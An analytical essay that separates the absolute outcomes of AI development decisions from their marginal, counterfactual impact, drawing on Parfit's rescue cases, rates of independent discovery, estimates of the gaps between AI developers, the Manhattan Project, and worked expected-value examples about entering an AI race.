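# Absolute Outcomes and Marginal Impact in Arguments About AI Safety Decisions

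## Absolute outcomes, marginal impact and how they are confused

The *absolute outcome* of a decision about AI is how good or bad the world is afterwards, whatever caused it. The decision's *marginal impact* is the difference it made, which is the outcome with the decision minus the outcome without it. The two can differ in size and even in sign. People often confuse them by judging a decision by the state of the world that follows it. If a company releases a powerful model and the world afterwards is dangerous, critics conclude that the company did wrong. If the world turns out safer than people feared, the company claims the credit. In either case, some of the danger or safety might have come about whatever the company did. Much of the argument over whether safety-minded people should build advanced AI at all, and over what governments should demand of those who do, depends on distinguishing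 the two.

### The trapped miners

The philosopher Derek Parfit explained the distinction in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a story he called the First Rescue Mission. A hundred miners are trapped in a shaft as floodwater rises. A lift will bring them all up if four people stand on a platform to supply the weight. Three people are going, and Parfit imagines himself as the fourth. He could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people on his own, in which case a fifth person who is standing by will take his place on the platform.

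If he joins the rescue, a hundred people live, and if he leaves, a hundred and ten do. A natural way to count, giving each rescuer an equal share of the total, leads to the wrong choice. Four rescuers save a hundred people, so each is credited with twenty-five, or with twenty if the fifth person joins too, as in Parfit's own calculation. Either figure is more than the ten he could save elsewhere, so on this method he should join. Parfit named the method the Share-of-the-Total View and put it first among five mistakes in "moral mathematics".

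Parfit then revises the method to see how much of it he can keep. A rescuer who joins also shrinks everyone else's share, so perhaps he should subtract that loss from his own share. With five on the platform, the fifth rescuer's share is twenty lives, but his joining cuts each of the other four shares from twenty-five to twenty, a total loss of twenty. That leaves him with nothing, so he should go and save the ten, which is the right answer. This revision fails in the Second Rescue Mission, where there are only four rescuers and all of them must join or the hundred die. One of them could instead save fifty people elsewhere. His share of the hundred is only twenty-five, yet if he leaves, fifty more people die than if he stays. So he must also add the seventy-five lives by which his joining raises the other three shares. Each rescuer then counts as saving the whole hundred, and dividing the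 lives into shares no longer affects the answer. Parfit replaces the shares with a simpler rule, which is to compare everything that people would gain and lose after each act and choose the act with the greater net sum.

As a formula:

*marginal impact of an act = value of the world with the act − value of the world without it*

Joining the First Rescue Mission scores 100 − 110, or minus ten lives. Joining the Second scores 100 − 50, or plus fifty.

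Most errors come from misreading the last term, "the world without it". This means the *counterfactual*, what would really have happened if the decision had gone the other way, including whatever other people would have done instead. It is a mistake to remove only the decision and hold everything else fixed. If we removed Parfit from the First Rescue Mission in this way, the three people left on the platform would be too few to save the hundred miners, who would drown. Comparing the actual outcome with this one would wrongly credit him with saving a hundred lives. Analysts also measure differences against a *baseline* that they choose for convenience, such as last year's model, which may not match the counterfactual.

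### The same sum for an AI company

In the AI version, the decision is usually made by a *frontier developer*, a company that builds models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Under a 2025 California law, reproduced in the legislation database AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), a company qualifies as a frontier developer if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

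The harm is usually a catastrophe, and people mean very different things by the word. The Californian law defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological attack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing such risks, reserves the term for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A percentage therefore means little until the speaker names the harm, because a 12% chance of an accident that kills sixty people and a 12% chance of human extinction call for different decisions.

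Nobody knows in advance whether a catastrophe will happen, so the values in the formula have to be *expected values*. An expected value is the sum of all possible results, each multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a new developer enters the field, and the total probability of catastrophe, the *absolute risk*, is then 12%. We can't tell from that figure alone whether entry did harm. If the risk would have been 10% without the newcomer, entry raised it by two percentage points. If it would have been 15%, perhaps because rivals would have raced ahead with weaker safeguards, entry lowered it by three. For a catastrophe that would kill a million people, that means 20,000 expected deaths added in the first case, or 30,000 prevented in the second.

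In practice the person judging is unsure which alternative is the real one. If she gives probability *p* to the 10% world and the rest to the 15% world, the expected risk without entry is 15 − 5*p* per cent, and entry lowers the risk as long as *p* is below 0.6. So someone who thinks it 55% likely that entry did harm should still count it, on these numbers, as a small improvement in expectation, because the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. (This sum covers only the catastrophe. A full one would include the medicines, wages, lost jobs and everything else that entry changes.)

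### Three mistakes

One mistake is to take credit for a good outcome that would have happened anyway. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its scaling policy, it said that the original had encouraged other companies to adopt somewhat similar standards, and noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The timing fits this claim, but it would fit equally well if all three companies had been responding to the same public worry, in which case the other frameworks would have appeared without Anthropic's policy. We would need to know what OpenAI and Google DeepMind were planning in the autumn of 2023 to tell which explanation is right, and the announcement includes no evidence about this.

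The same doubt applies to the AI safety movement as a whole. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *The AI people have been right a lot*, one participant argues that governments might have turned to AI without the movement's help, since their statements mostly emphasise deepfake pornography and jobs. The participant adds that companies would also have paid for interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model), because customers dislike systems whose workings they can't see. The participant is right to consider what would have happened without the movement, but has about as little evidence as there is for the claims being disputed. A commercial motive for some interpretability work does not show that companies would have done as much of it, or done it as early.

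The reverse mistake is to condemn an act because the world after it is dangerous. In a thread under *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a commenter suspects this error behind the view that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, does more harm than good. The commenter suggests that people who hold this view have compared two scenarios. In the first, the research succeeds and humanity survives. In the second, the research also makes AI more capable, and a company builds a superintelligence that kills everyone. They reject the research because they think the second scenario is more likely. The commenter correctly calls this "the wrong comparison to make", since superintelligence may kill everyone with or without the research. The research should be judged by how much it changes the probability of that outcome.

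In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was leaving a grant-making organisation to help design the character of Anthropic's models. He puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing or playing an important part in the disaster. He still judges the company net positive in expectation, and feels worse about the current AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic.

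A critic can disagree with Carlsmith by arguing that Anthropic speeds up the race by more than it improves safety, but saying that the risk is in double digits doesn't contradict him. Critics can also object that he gives no estimate of the difference Anthropic makes, that he was about to take the company's salary and planned to accept its equity, and that he says he is less sure than he would like to be. He also notices the hole-in-the-world problem in his own thought experiment, since picturing a world without Anthropic properly means picturing what all its staff would be doing instead. Some of them would presumably be doing safety research somewhere else.

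The remaining mistake is to assume that one's action makes no difference. "Someone else would do it anyway" is sometimes true. In one of Parfit's cases, a rescuer can save either J's life or K's arm. He knows that someone else will certainly save J if he does not, and that nobody else can save K's arm. He should save the arm, because J will live either way, but this conclusion depends on his being certain. If the chance that someone else steps in is only 90%, saving J is worth a tenth of a life in expectation, and most people would rather give up an arm than run a one-in-ten risk of death. A developer who says that a rival would have built the same dangerous system is making the same argument as a rescuer who leaves J to someone else, and owes the same evidence that the other party would have acted.

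That evidence is often missing. People commonly defend the release of *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, by saying that equivalent tools already exist. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) agrees that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible. But it also finds that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with those existing tools. Without that comparison, people can only guess that the added risk is minimal.

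People also tend to treat small differences as no difference. Parfit gives the example of voting in an American presidential election, where he puts the chance of deciding the result at about one in a hundred million. Because the result affects two hundred million Americans, the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is twice the average benefit per person, so voting is worthwhile if that average is more than half the burden of voting. The number of people affected makes up for the low probability. Similarly, a developer who changes the probability of a global catastrophe by a thousandth of a percentage point changes the expected death toll by up to 80,000 if eight billion people are exposed.

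### What absolute risk is for

Absolute risk is still a coherent idea. It is relevant to different questions, some of which matter more than how much any one company contributes.

An estimate of the total risk shows how urgent the situation is. If the total risk is 12%, all possible decisions together could remove at most twelve percentage points, which would justify an enormous effort. If it is one in a million, even a perfect policy could remove little. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, gave roughly even odds of things going well in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, and said that humanity was taking far more risk than it should. Even if those odds describe an emergency, they don't establish whether Karnofsky should resign.

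Absolute risk also bears on what a society should permit. The people who would die in a catastrophe care about its total probability, however little each contributor added. Carlsmith thinks that no private company should have the power to expose all of humanity to such a danger, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company, including Anthropic, develop superintelligence with what is known today. He adds that this does not mean Anthropic should shut down on its own in the current situation. The two judgements are consistent because the first is about what any company should be allowed to do, and the second is about what one company should do while the others continue.

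A regulator who looks only at differences in risk could also miss a slow rise in the total. *Marginal risk*, as AI companies commonly use the term, is the risk that one system or developer adds to a stated baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that if the baseline keeps moving, absolute risk can climb across the industry without anyone detecting it. If each of twenty releases adds half a point of risk to the one before, the total rises by ten points, even though every release could pass a test that allows a half-point increase.

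The Californian law addresses this by excluding from its definition of catastrophic risk any information a model provides that the public can already get, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (the law's term for a large general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore argue that the information was already in a textbook, but not that a rival's chatbot would have provided it. This makes sense for a legislature because it can regulate the rival too.

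### Whose decision it is

The right comparison therefore depends on who is choosing. Suppose three developers are racing in the 12% world. If one stops and the other two continue, the risk falls to 11%. If a government restrains all three, it falls to 4%. The marginal impact of the company's decision is one percentage point, and the marginal impact of the government's is eight. A company would be wrong to claim eight points for its own withdrawal, and a minister would be wrong to decline to legislate because stopping any single company lowers the risk by only one point.

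The same thing happens with good deeds. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* describes a case in which $1 million reached effective charities only because a donor, Victoria, and two organisations all acted. Each had a marginal impact of $1 million, and their joint impact was also $1 million, not $3 million, because Victoria's marginal impact compares what happened with a world in which only she didn't act, while the joint impact compares it with a world in which none of them did.

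A company usually has to take much of its rivals' conduct as given. Anthropic makes this argument in its scaling policy: if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others pressed on without strong ones, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. On that account the one-point gain above might really be a loss. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the conclusion, and it concedes that the situation has not yet arisen, so this is a forecast that needs checking. Nor are rivals fixed like the weather. A company can lobby, publish what it finds, or promise to hold back if the others do, and the effects of those choices on rivals belong in its sum. (Parfit would add that an act which makes no difference by itself can still be wrong as one of a set of acts that together do harm.)

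Employees of the leading companies have described the problem in similar terms. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of them signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories acknowledged that competitive pressure keeps any one laboratory from slowing down. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all would do better if all held back. OpenAI had gone further in June, arguing that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, and "not private companies acting alone", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). These companies would all prefer that their competitors be held back by caution too, so their statements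 should be treated with some care. But the dilemma they describe is real, and a government can require all of them to slow down, which no company can do.

Governments face a similar limit. A national government can change what its own companies do, but it has to estimate how foreign ones will respond. Only an agreement between states lets them decide together what both domestic and foreign companies will do. An employee's decision is smaller in scope than the company's. Carlsmith says that even if Anthropic were net negative, that would not settle whether he should work there, since his own work might still improve matters. He would then have to compare Anthropic with him in the job to Anthropic with whoever would take it instead.

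## Estimating what would happen otherwise

We can observe what happened after Carlsmith took the job at Anthropic, but we can only estimate what would have happened if somebody else had taken it. Every such comparison relies on an estimate like this. People usually make it in their heads in a few seconds, but writing it down, though slower, shows where it is weak.

### From a decision to a number

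Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish the weights of a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Its managers should start by listing their realistic alternatives. They could sell access through the company's own servers, where staff can watch for abuse, or they could wait six months while software firms fix the flaws. Never building the model is no longer an option, because it already exists. The marginal impact of publishing depends on which alternative it is compared with, so the managers have to specify one. In this example, they compare publishing with selling access.

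Next they project the world forward without publication, rivals included, to a fixed date such as two years from now. They will find several plausible futures, and should give each one a probability and an estimate of the harm. With invented numbers:

| If the company does not publish | Probability | Chance of a major cyberattack within two years |
|---|---|---|
| A rival publishes similar weights within three months | 50% | 8% |
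| A rival does so after about a year | 30% | 6% |
| Nobody does so within two years | 20% | 3% |

Weighting each risk by its probability gives an average of 6.4%. If publishing would make the risk 8.5%, its marginal impact is 2.1 percentage points. A manager who considers only the most likely future compares 8.5% with 8% and gets 0.5 percentage points, less than a quarter of the right figure. The manager is right that the first row is the most likely, but leaves out the other rows, which hold half of the probability.

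The managers should also say in advance what evidence would change the numbers. If a rival announces a release date, the first row might rise to 90% and the other two fall to 6% and 4%, which lowers the marginal impact to about 0.8 points. If governments ban such releases and the ban looks likely to hold, most of the probability moves to the last row and the marginal impact rises towards 5.5 points. Real estimates would be guesses too, but a critic could at least point to the row she disagrees with.

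### Before and after

Comparing the world before and after a decision measures the decision's effect only if nothing else was changing, and in AI other things are always changing. People often use this comparison as a shortcut because they can observe both states.

Suppose the yearly chance of a major AI-assisted attack on a country's power grid is 2%. The government then makes companies test their models for hacking ability, and the next year the chance is 4%. The rule seems to have failed, or even to have done harm. But models were improving all the while, and without the rule the chance would have reached 5%. So the rule lowered the risk by one point in a year when the risk doubled. In general:

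*before-and-after change = change that would have happened anyway + marginal impact*

Here that is 2 = 3 − 1, and only the 2 can be observed.

To separate the two terms, an analyst needs evidence about what would have happened without the rule. She can extend the earlier trend or look at a similar country that passed no such rule, but both methods can mislead. The trend might have changed anyway, and the rule may push attackers into the other country, which would raise attacks there and make the rule look more effective than it is. The same problem arises when a developer tests a new model only against last year's, or when a regulator assumes that today's conditions would otherwise have lasted.

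### Inevitable by when?

People often describe the change that would have happened anyway as inevitable. Elmore (2025), who campaigns for a pause in AI development, objects to this habit among effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *EAs forgot what "marginal" means*, Elmore explains that thinking "at the margin" originally meant taking the people now working on a problem as given and asking what a newcomer should add. Elmore complains that people now take predicted events as given too, and plan around developments that may never happen, either because they were never going to or because somebody prevented them.

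Elmore is right that a forecast is not a fact. But taking only the present actors as given also involves a forecast, because it assumes they will carry on as they are. Since we have to predict something, we should attach a date and a probability to the prediction.

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone builds a certain dangerous system. The chance that someone has built it after *n* years is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41% after five years and 88% after twenty. It is fair to call the system inevitable over a century, but not over five years. A company that builds it today removes an average wait of about ten years, in which other people could have prepared defences or agreed not to build it. So building it now may do a great deal of harm, even if someone was sure to build it eventually.

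### How often someone else has the same idea

Much of the evidence that others would have done the same work comes from the history of science, where people have often made the same discovery independently. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for patents on the telephone at almost the same time. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 such cases. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* reports that the sociologist Robert Merton found about 260 in 1961, and that he noted scholars had repeatedly rediscovered the pattern since at least the early nineteenth century.

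As John Hedley Brooke recounts it, Merton thought that independent discovery was the rule, and that when a discovery had only one author, others would have made it if they hadn't been forestalled. On this view, if Darwin had not got there first, someone else would have. Any case can be made to fit this account, because a single discoverer can always be explained as the one who got there before the others. Even so, some lawyers take the pattern seriously enough to question the patent system. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, argues that if patents are meant only for inventions that others in the field couldn't have made, America should issue very few, and surely not 200,000 a year.

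A list of independent discoveries shows that they happen, but not how often. Clancy makes this objection in *How common is independent discovery?* and reviews studies that tried to measure the rate. Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966, and 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were on average halfway through, about 2.5% of projects would be beaten before they were finished. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biology, where scientists deposit their models of proteins in a confidential database before publication, so the database includes both teams working on the same protein even if one gets no credit. They found multiple discovery for 2.9% of proteins. In evolutionary medicine, a team led by Painter looked for new technical terms that lasted, and found that 5.6% of them were introduced by more than one paper in the same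 year. Clancy thinks this figure is too high, because one author might have written both papers.

The rate for patents is far lower. Until 2013 the American patent office held a formal contest when two parties claimed the same invention, and it decided 1,329 of these contests between 1998 and 2014. Clancy divides that by some 6.3 million successful applications and gets about 0.02%.

These are rates of *simultaneous* discovery, whereas the counterfactual depends on whether anyone would have made the discovery later. Clancy estimates this by assuming that someone else has the same 2–3% chance of publishing an abandoned idea each year. The chance that nobody has published it after twenty years is then 54–67%. So most ordinary papers, if their authors had dropped them, might have stayed unwritten for decades. The history of separated scientific communities fits this to some extent. When the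 First World War cut German scientists off from Allied ones, the topics of their papers drifted further apart each year. After the Soviet Union opened up, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for twenty years to a Soviet colleague, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

Ideas that everyone can see are important, however, are more likely to be discovered by someone else. The most popular group of proteins in Hill and Stein's data attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being discovered each year, as Clancy supposes, the chance that it goes undiscovered for twenty years is only 12%. Clancy concludes that the main course of science is robust, but that its details could have turned out differently.

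If one company doesn't build a more capable AI model, another very likely will, because companies all expect such models to matter and are spending heavily on them. But if the inventor of an unfashionable safety technique gives up, the field may wait a long time for someone else to develop it. This suggests that people working on neglected safety ideas are harder to replace than people making models larger.

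None of these studies shows that the timing or the safety would have been the same. Painter's team counted two papers as simultaneous if they appeared in the same year, and a year is a long time in AI. In structural biology, a protein has the same shape whichever team solves it, but an AI model depends on its developer, who chooses the training data, the safeguards and the customers. According to (Roughly) Daily (2025), Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle independently invented the jet engine in the 1930s. Von Ohain was German and Whittle was British, and it mattered to both countries which of them had working jets first.

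### How far apart the developers are

For AI we can do better than the general history of science, because researchers measure how far each developer trails the leader. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines models' results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between 19 February and 16 April 2026, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model that scored between 156.1 and 156.7, a spread much smaller than the margins of error. A week later OpenAI released one that scored 158.2. The leaders were just as close in the summer. From the release dates that scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, gives, Anthropic's Fable 5 came out thirty days before OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On this evidence the leading American companies are weeks apart, or at most about two months. (Release dates are an imperfect guide, since a company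 may hold back a finished model.)

Open-weight models are further behind. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three in their organisation's previous estimate. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so Kimi was at least five months behind. But the margin of error around Kimi's score runs from 148 to 159, which includes the scores of Gemini 3 Pro and all the spring models above. The lag for any single model is therefore very rough, and the average is more reliable.

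Epoch AI found that Chinese developers, open or closed, lagged American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model upset the estimates of six to twelve months that had reassured American policymakers. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, estimated that the gap had shrunk to weeks, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi, put it at four months or more, with six as the best guess. By 27 November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, was warning of a gap of up to nine months, as Chinese laboratories struggled with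 export controls and a crackdown on *distillation* (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

Informed people can look at one model and estimate a gap of anywhere from two weeks to six months, partly because they look at different skills. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Kimi K3 took first place in a ranking of code for web pages but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, far behind the best American models. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' testing institutes (UK AISI and CAISI), also found it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. Someone worried about cyberattacks should use the hacking gap and ignore the web page ranking.

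A lag of a given number of months also means a larger gap in capability when AI is improving faster, which is what thezvi means by saying that "the months are denser now". According to scaling01, the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that pace, a developer six months behind can handle tasks about a third as long as the leader's. If the doubling took eight months, the same developer could handle tasks about 60% as long.

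The bigger problem is that all of these figures describe the gap when everyone is racing. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that anyone considering a slowdown should ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. It divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models. If American models improve more slowly, the second part should slow down too, because there is less to copy. The homegrown part may be hard to speed up, since chips are scarce. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, Minimax and Zhipu AI, combined.

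I would be wrong, then, to treat a six-month lead as permission to delay for six months. If one American company stops, the others replace it within weeks, and the Chinese lag hardly matters. If they all slow down together, China is the relevant rival and would probably take longer than the measured gap to catch up, though nobody can say how much longer without knowing how large the derived part is.

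### The German bomb

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb had to estimate a rival's progress with much less information. German chemists had split uranium in 1938, and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists alive. Refugee scientists such as Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi were extremely worried, and many people believed Germany might be up to two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Many of those who joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, thought the alternative to an Allied bomb was a Nazi one.

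They were mistaken. According to the museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, and they never turned their research into an industrial programme. The Allies didn't know this. Their intelligence came in fragments from many sources, and uncertainty and fear of the worst case led them to assume that Germany was trying to build a bomb (Preston 2017).

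Evidence that Germany had no atomic bomb came two years late. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, who led a mission to investigate German atomic research, reached Strasbourg just behind the Allied troops. The German scientists there wouldn't talk, but they had left papers, including letters to and from Heisenberg, which Goudsmit and a colleague read, as HistoryNet recounts. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time. When captured German physicists heard about Hiroshima in August 1945, they didn't believe it. Heisenberg suggested that some American dilettante had bluffed his superiors, according to the transcripts in Restricted Data's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013).

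I don't think this makes the original decision foolish. A Nazi bomb would have been so terrible that even a 10% chance of one justified a large effort in 1942. The failure was that, as evidence came in, hardly anyone revised the estimate or acted on the revision.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009), he recalled seeing, soon after he arrived at Los Alamos in early 1944, how enormous an effort the Americans needed even with resources almost untouched by the war. He realised that the Germans could not be close. He had no source in Berlin, so he judged their progress by the difficulty of his own side's work. Late that year, when it became clear that Germany had abandoned its project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The museum's *Joseph Rotblat's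 Interview* calls him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project for moral reasons.

In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat asked why colleagues who had shared his motive stayed. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists were not troubled by the matter at all. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had told Rotblat over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

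### Signs of a bad counterfactual

The reason for building the bomb at Los Alamos changed during the project. Such a change is grounds for suspicion, though the new reason can be a good one. Shortening the war with Japan might have justified the bomb, but the alternative was now an invasion or a blockade rather than a Nazi bomb, so a new comparison was needed. Likewise, if an AI company says it must hurry because of one rival, and that rival then falls behind, the company should redo its estimate before it names another rival.

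Motivated reasoning also affects which alternative people choose for comparison. A company may compare itself with a reckless competitor when it defends a release, and with a world without safeguards when it claims credit for its safety policy. Both comparisons make the company look good, but they can't both describe what would have happened. People look harder for evidence that they want to find, though a forecast can still be right when the forecaster has a stake in the answer. It helps to choose the alternative before working out which conclusion it supports, or to let a critic choose it.

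If the winner of an AI race keeps its lead for a year, a comparison that ends when it wins leaves out most of what the race changed. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks what an American developer would do after beating China to human-level AI by a year, when its success had shown China that such AI was possible and given it every reason to follow. Gwern argues that the Manhattan Project's leaders should have asked the same question about the Soviet Union once the German threat had gone.

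An estimate that hasn't been thought through is easiest to spot when it gives a single scenario with no uncertainty, such as "if we stop, China will get there first". Someone who has thought it through can say when China would get there, how likely that is and how far behind China is now, and can describe a second scenario that is nearly as likely. They can also name an observation that would change their mind. For Rotblat, that observation was the size of the American effort, which thousands of other people at Los Alamos could also see.

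## Testing the claim that someone else will build it

Rotblat left Los Alamos once he no longer believed that Germany was close to a bomb. Many people who build advanced AI believe that their rivals are close to building it too, and they have given this as a reason to start a company and, in one famous case, as a consolation for a life's work. The claim that someone else will build it is usually stated in one sentence, but it depends on several separate estimates and can fail if any of them is wrong.

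### What the builders said

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had decided "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit to hold the technology for the world and start-up-like pay for the staff. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of correspondence that came out around Musk's later lawsuit, both reproduce the email. Altman and Musk announced OpenAI in December 2015.

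Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI systems, has made this claim about his own past work. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse": "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Fortune, 2023). In December 2025, in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Zhao (2025) asked him whether his work had helped push humanity into a dangerous future. Hinton said that without him things might have been "delayed a week or two", and that he therefore didn't feel very guilty.

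Anthropic makes a version of this argument in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values it wants its Claude models to have. The company acknowledges that it is developing what it believes may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and calls this "a calculated bet". It says that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who focus on safety less.

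### The excuse and the positive case

Hinton's argument is an excuse, which works only if his marginal impact was close to zero. Anthropic is arguing in favor of building, so its marginal impact has to be well above zero, meaning that its presence at the frontier makes the world safer. A developer can't use both arguments about the same act. If another company would have built the same system just as safely and just as soon, the developer has done no harm by building it, but also had no safety reason to build it.

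Glover (1975) observed that most people don't take the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously, yet find it hard to answer if they think only consequences matter. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) explains why. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can condemn an act only when it makes a difference, so they seem unable to object to any one of many acts that together do great harm.

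One answer is that acts that seem to change nothing often change something. Pomona College's notes on Glover's essay (2021) describe his idea of a spiral, in which a political party that loses some support looks less worth voting for and so loses more. A scientist who leaves a dangerous project may likewise make it easier for the next one to leave. Glover also considers the argument that it can be unfair not to do your part even when your part makes no difference. If so, the scientist would have a reason to abstain however likely it is that someone else would take their place.

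### What the claim has to include

The *replacement probability* is the chance that someone else builds a comparable system if this developer does not. Altman's "almost definitely not" is instead about whether anyone could stop humanity from ever developing AI. He could have been right about that and wrong to think that Google would develop it within twenty years. Anthropic's argument has the same problem, because "regardless" does not specify a date.

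What happens if nobody else builds the system also matters. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits "or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". These are two different counterfactuals. In the first, nobody builds AI, so people lose benefits such as new medicines but also avoid the risk. In the second, an authoritarian government builds it, and people may still get some of those medicines. Either could happen, but not both, so adding the full harm of each overstates the harm of not building AI.

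Even if others are certain to build a system, a developer may make it arrive sooner, so the claim also needs an estimate of how much later it would arrive without that developer. Hinton gives one, a week or two, but it seems too short. He worked on neural networks for decades, including long periods when most of the field had given up on them, and Clancy's figures suggest that other researchers take longest to publish unfashionable ideas. More people were working on image recognition by 2012, when Hinton and two students made their breakthrough, so his estimate may be about right for that result but far too short for the work that led up to it.

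A delay gives people time to make AI safer, but it would also mean that more people die before doctors can cure their diseases. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

The relative safety of the two builders also matters. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of disaster from AI development depends on what safeguards developers use, how carefully they train their models and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong, so it isn't fixed. With many companies able to build powerful AI, Amodei argues, how they build it matters as well as whether they do. This is a good reason to think it matters who builds AI, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic would build it more safely than whoever would take its place. Having many able rivals also makes it less likely that the careful company builds it first.

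The last part is the effect on other companies, since another serious competitor may hurry them or improve their practices. Askell and colleagues say that commercial success gives Anthropic more influence over policy and industry norms, and Amodei hopes for a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. In his email, Altman doesn't consider how Google might react to a well-funded rival.

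### A worked example

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to enter the race to build some powerful system. The numbers are invented. If it enters, it has a 30% chance of being first, and its system would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. Otherwise a rival is first, and because the newcomer has hurried the rivals, their system carries a risk of 22%. The total risk if the developer enters is:

*0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 22% = 3% + 15.4% = 18.4%*

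If it abstains, the rivals take a little more care and their system carries a risk of 20%. There is a 95% chance that one of them builds it and a 5% chance that nobody does. The total risk is then:

*0.95 × 20% = 19%*

So entry lowers the risk by 0.6 percentage points. Starting from 19%, entry first makes it certain that somebody builds the system, which adds 1 point. In 30% of cases, it replaces a rival whose risk is 20% with a developer whose risk is 10%, which subtracts 3 points. In the other 70%, it raises the rivals' risk by two points, which adds 1.4. The 3-point reduction from the developer's greater care is therefore larger than the 2.4 points that its entry adds.

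Now suppose the chance that a rival builds the system anyway is 90% instead of 95%. The risk without entry falls to 18%, and the same developer, just as careful as before, raises the risk by 0.4 points. The break-even point is:

*replacement probability at break-even = total risk with entry ÷ rivals' risk without entry = 18.4 ÷ 20 = 92%*

The other estimates have break-even points too. Each row below changes one number and leaves the rest as they were.

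| Estimate | Value in the example | Entry does harm if the true value is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival builds the system if the developer abstains | 95% | below 92% |
| Developer's chance of being first | 30% | below 25% |
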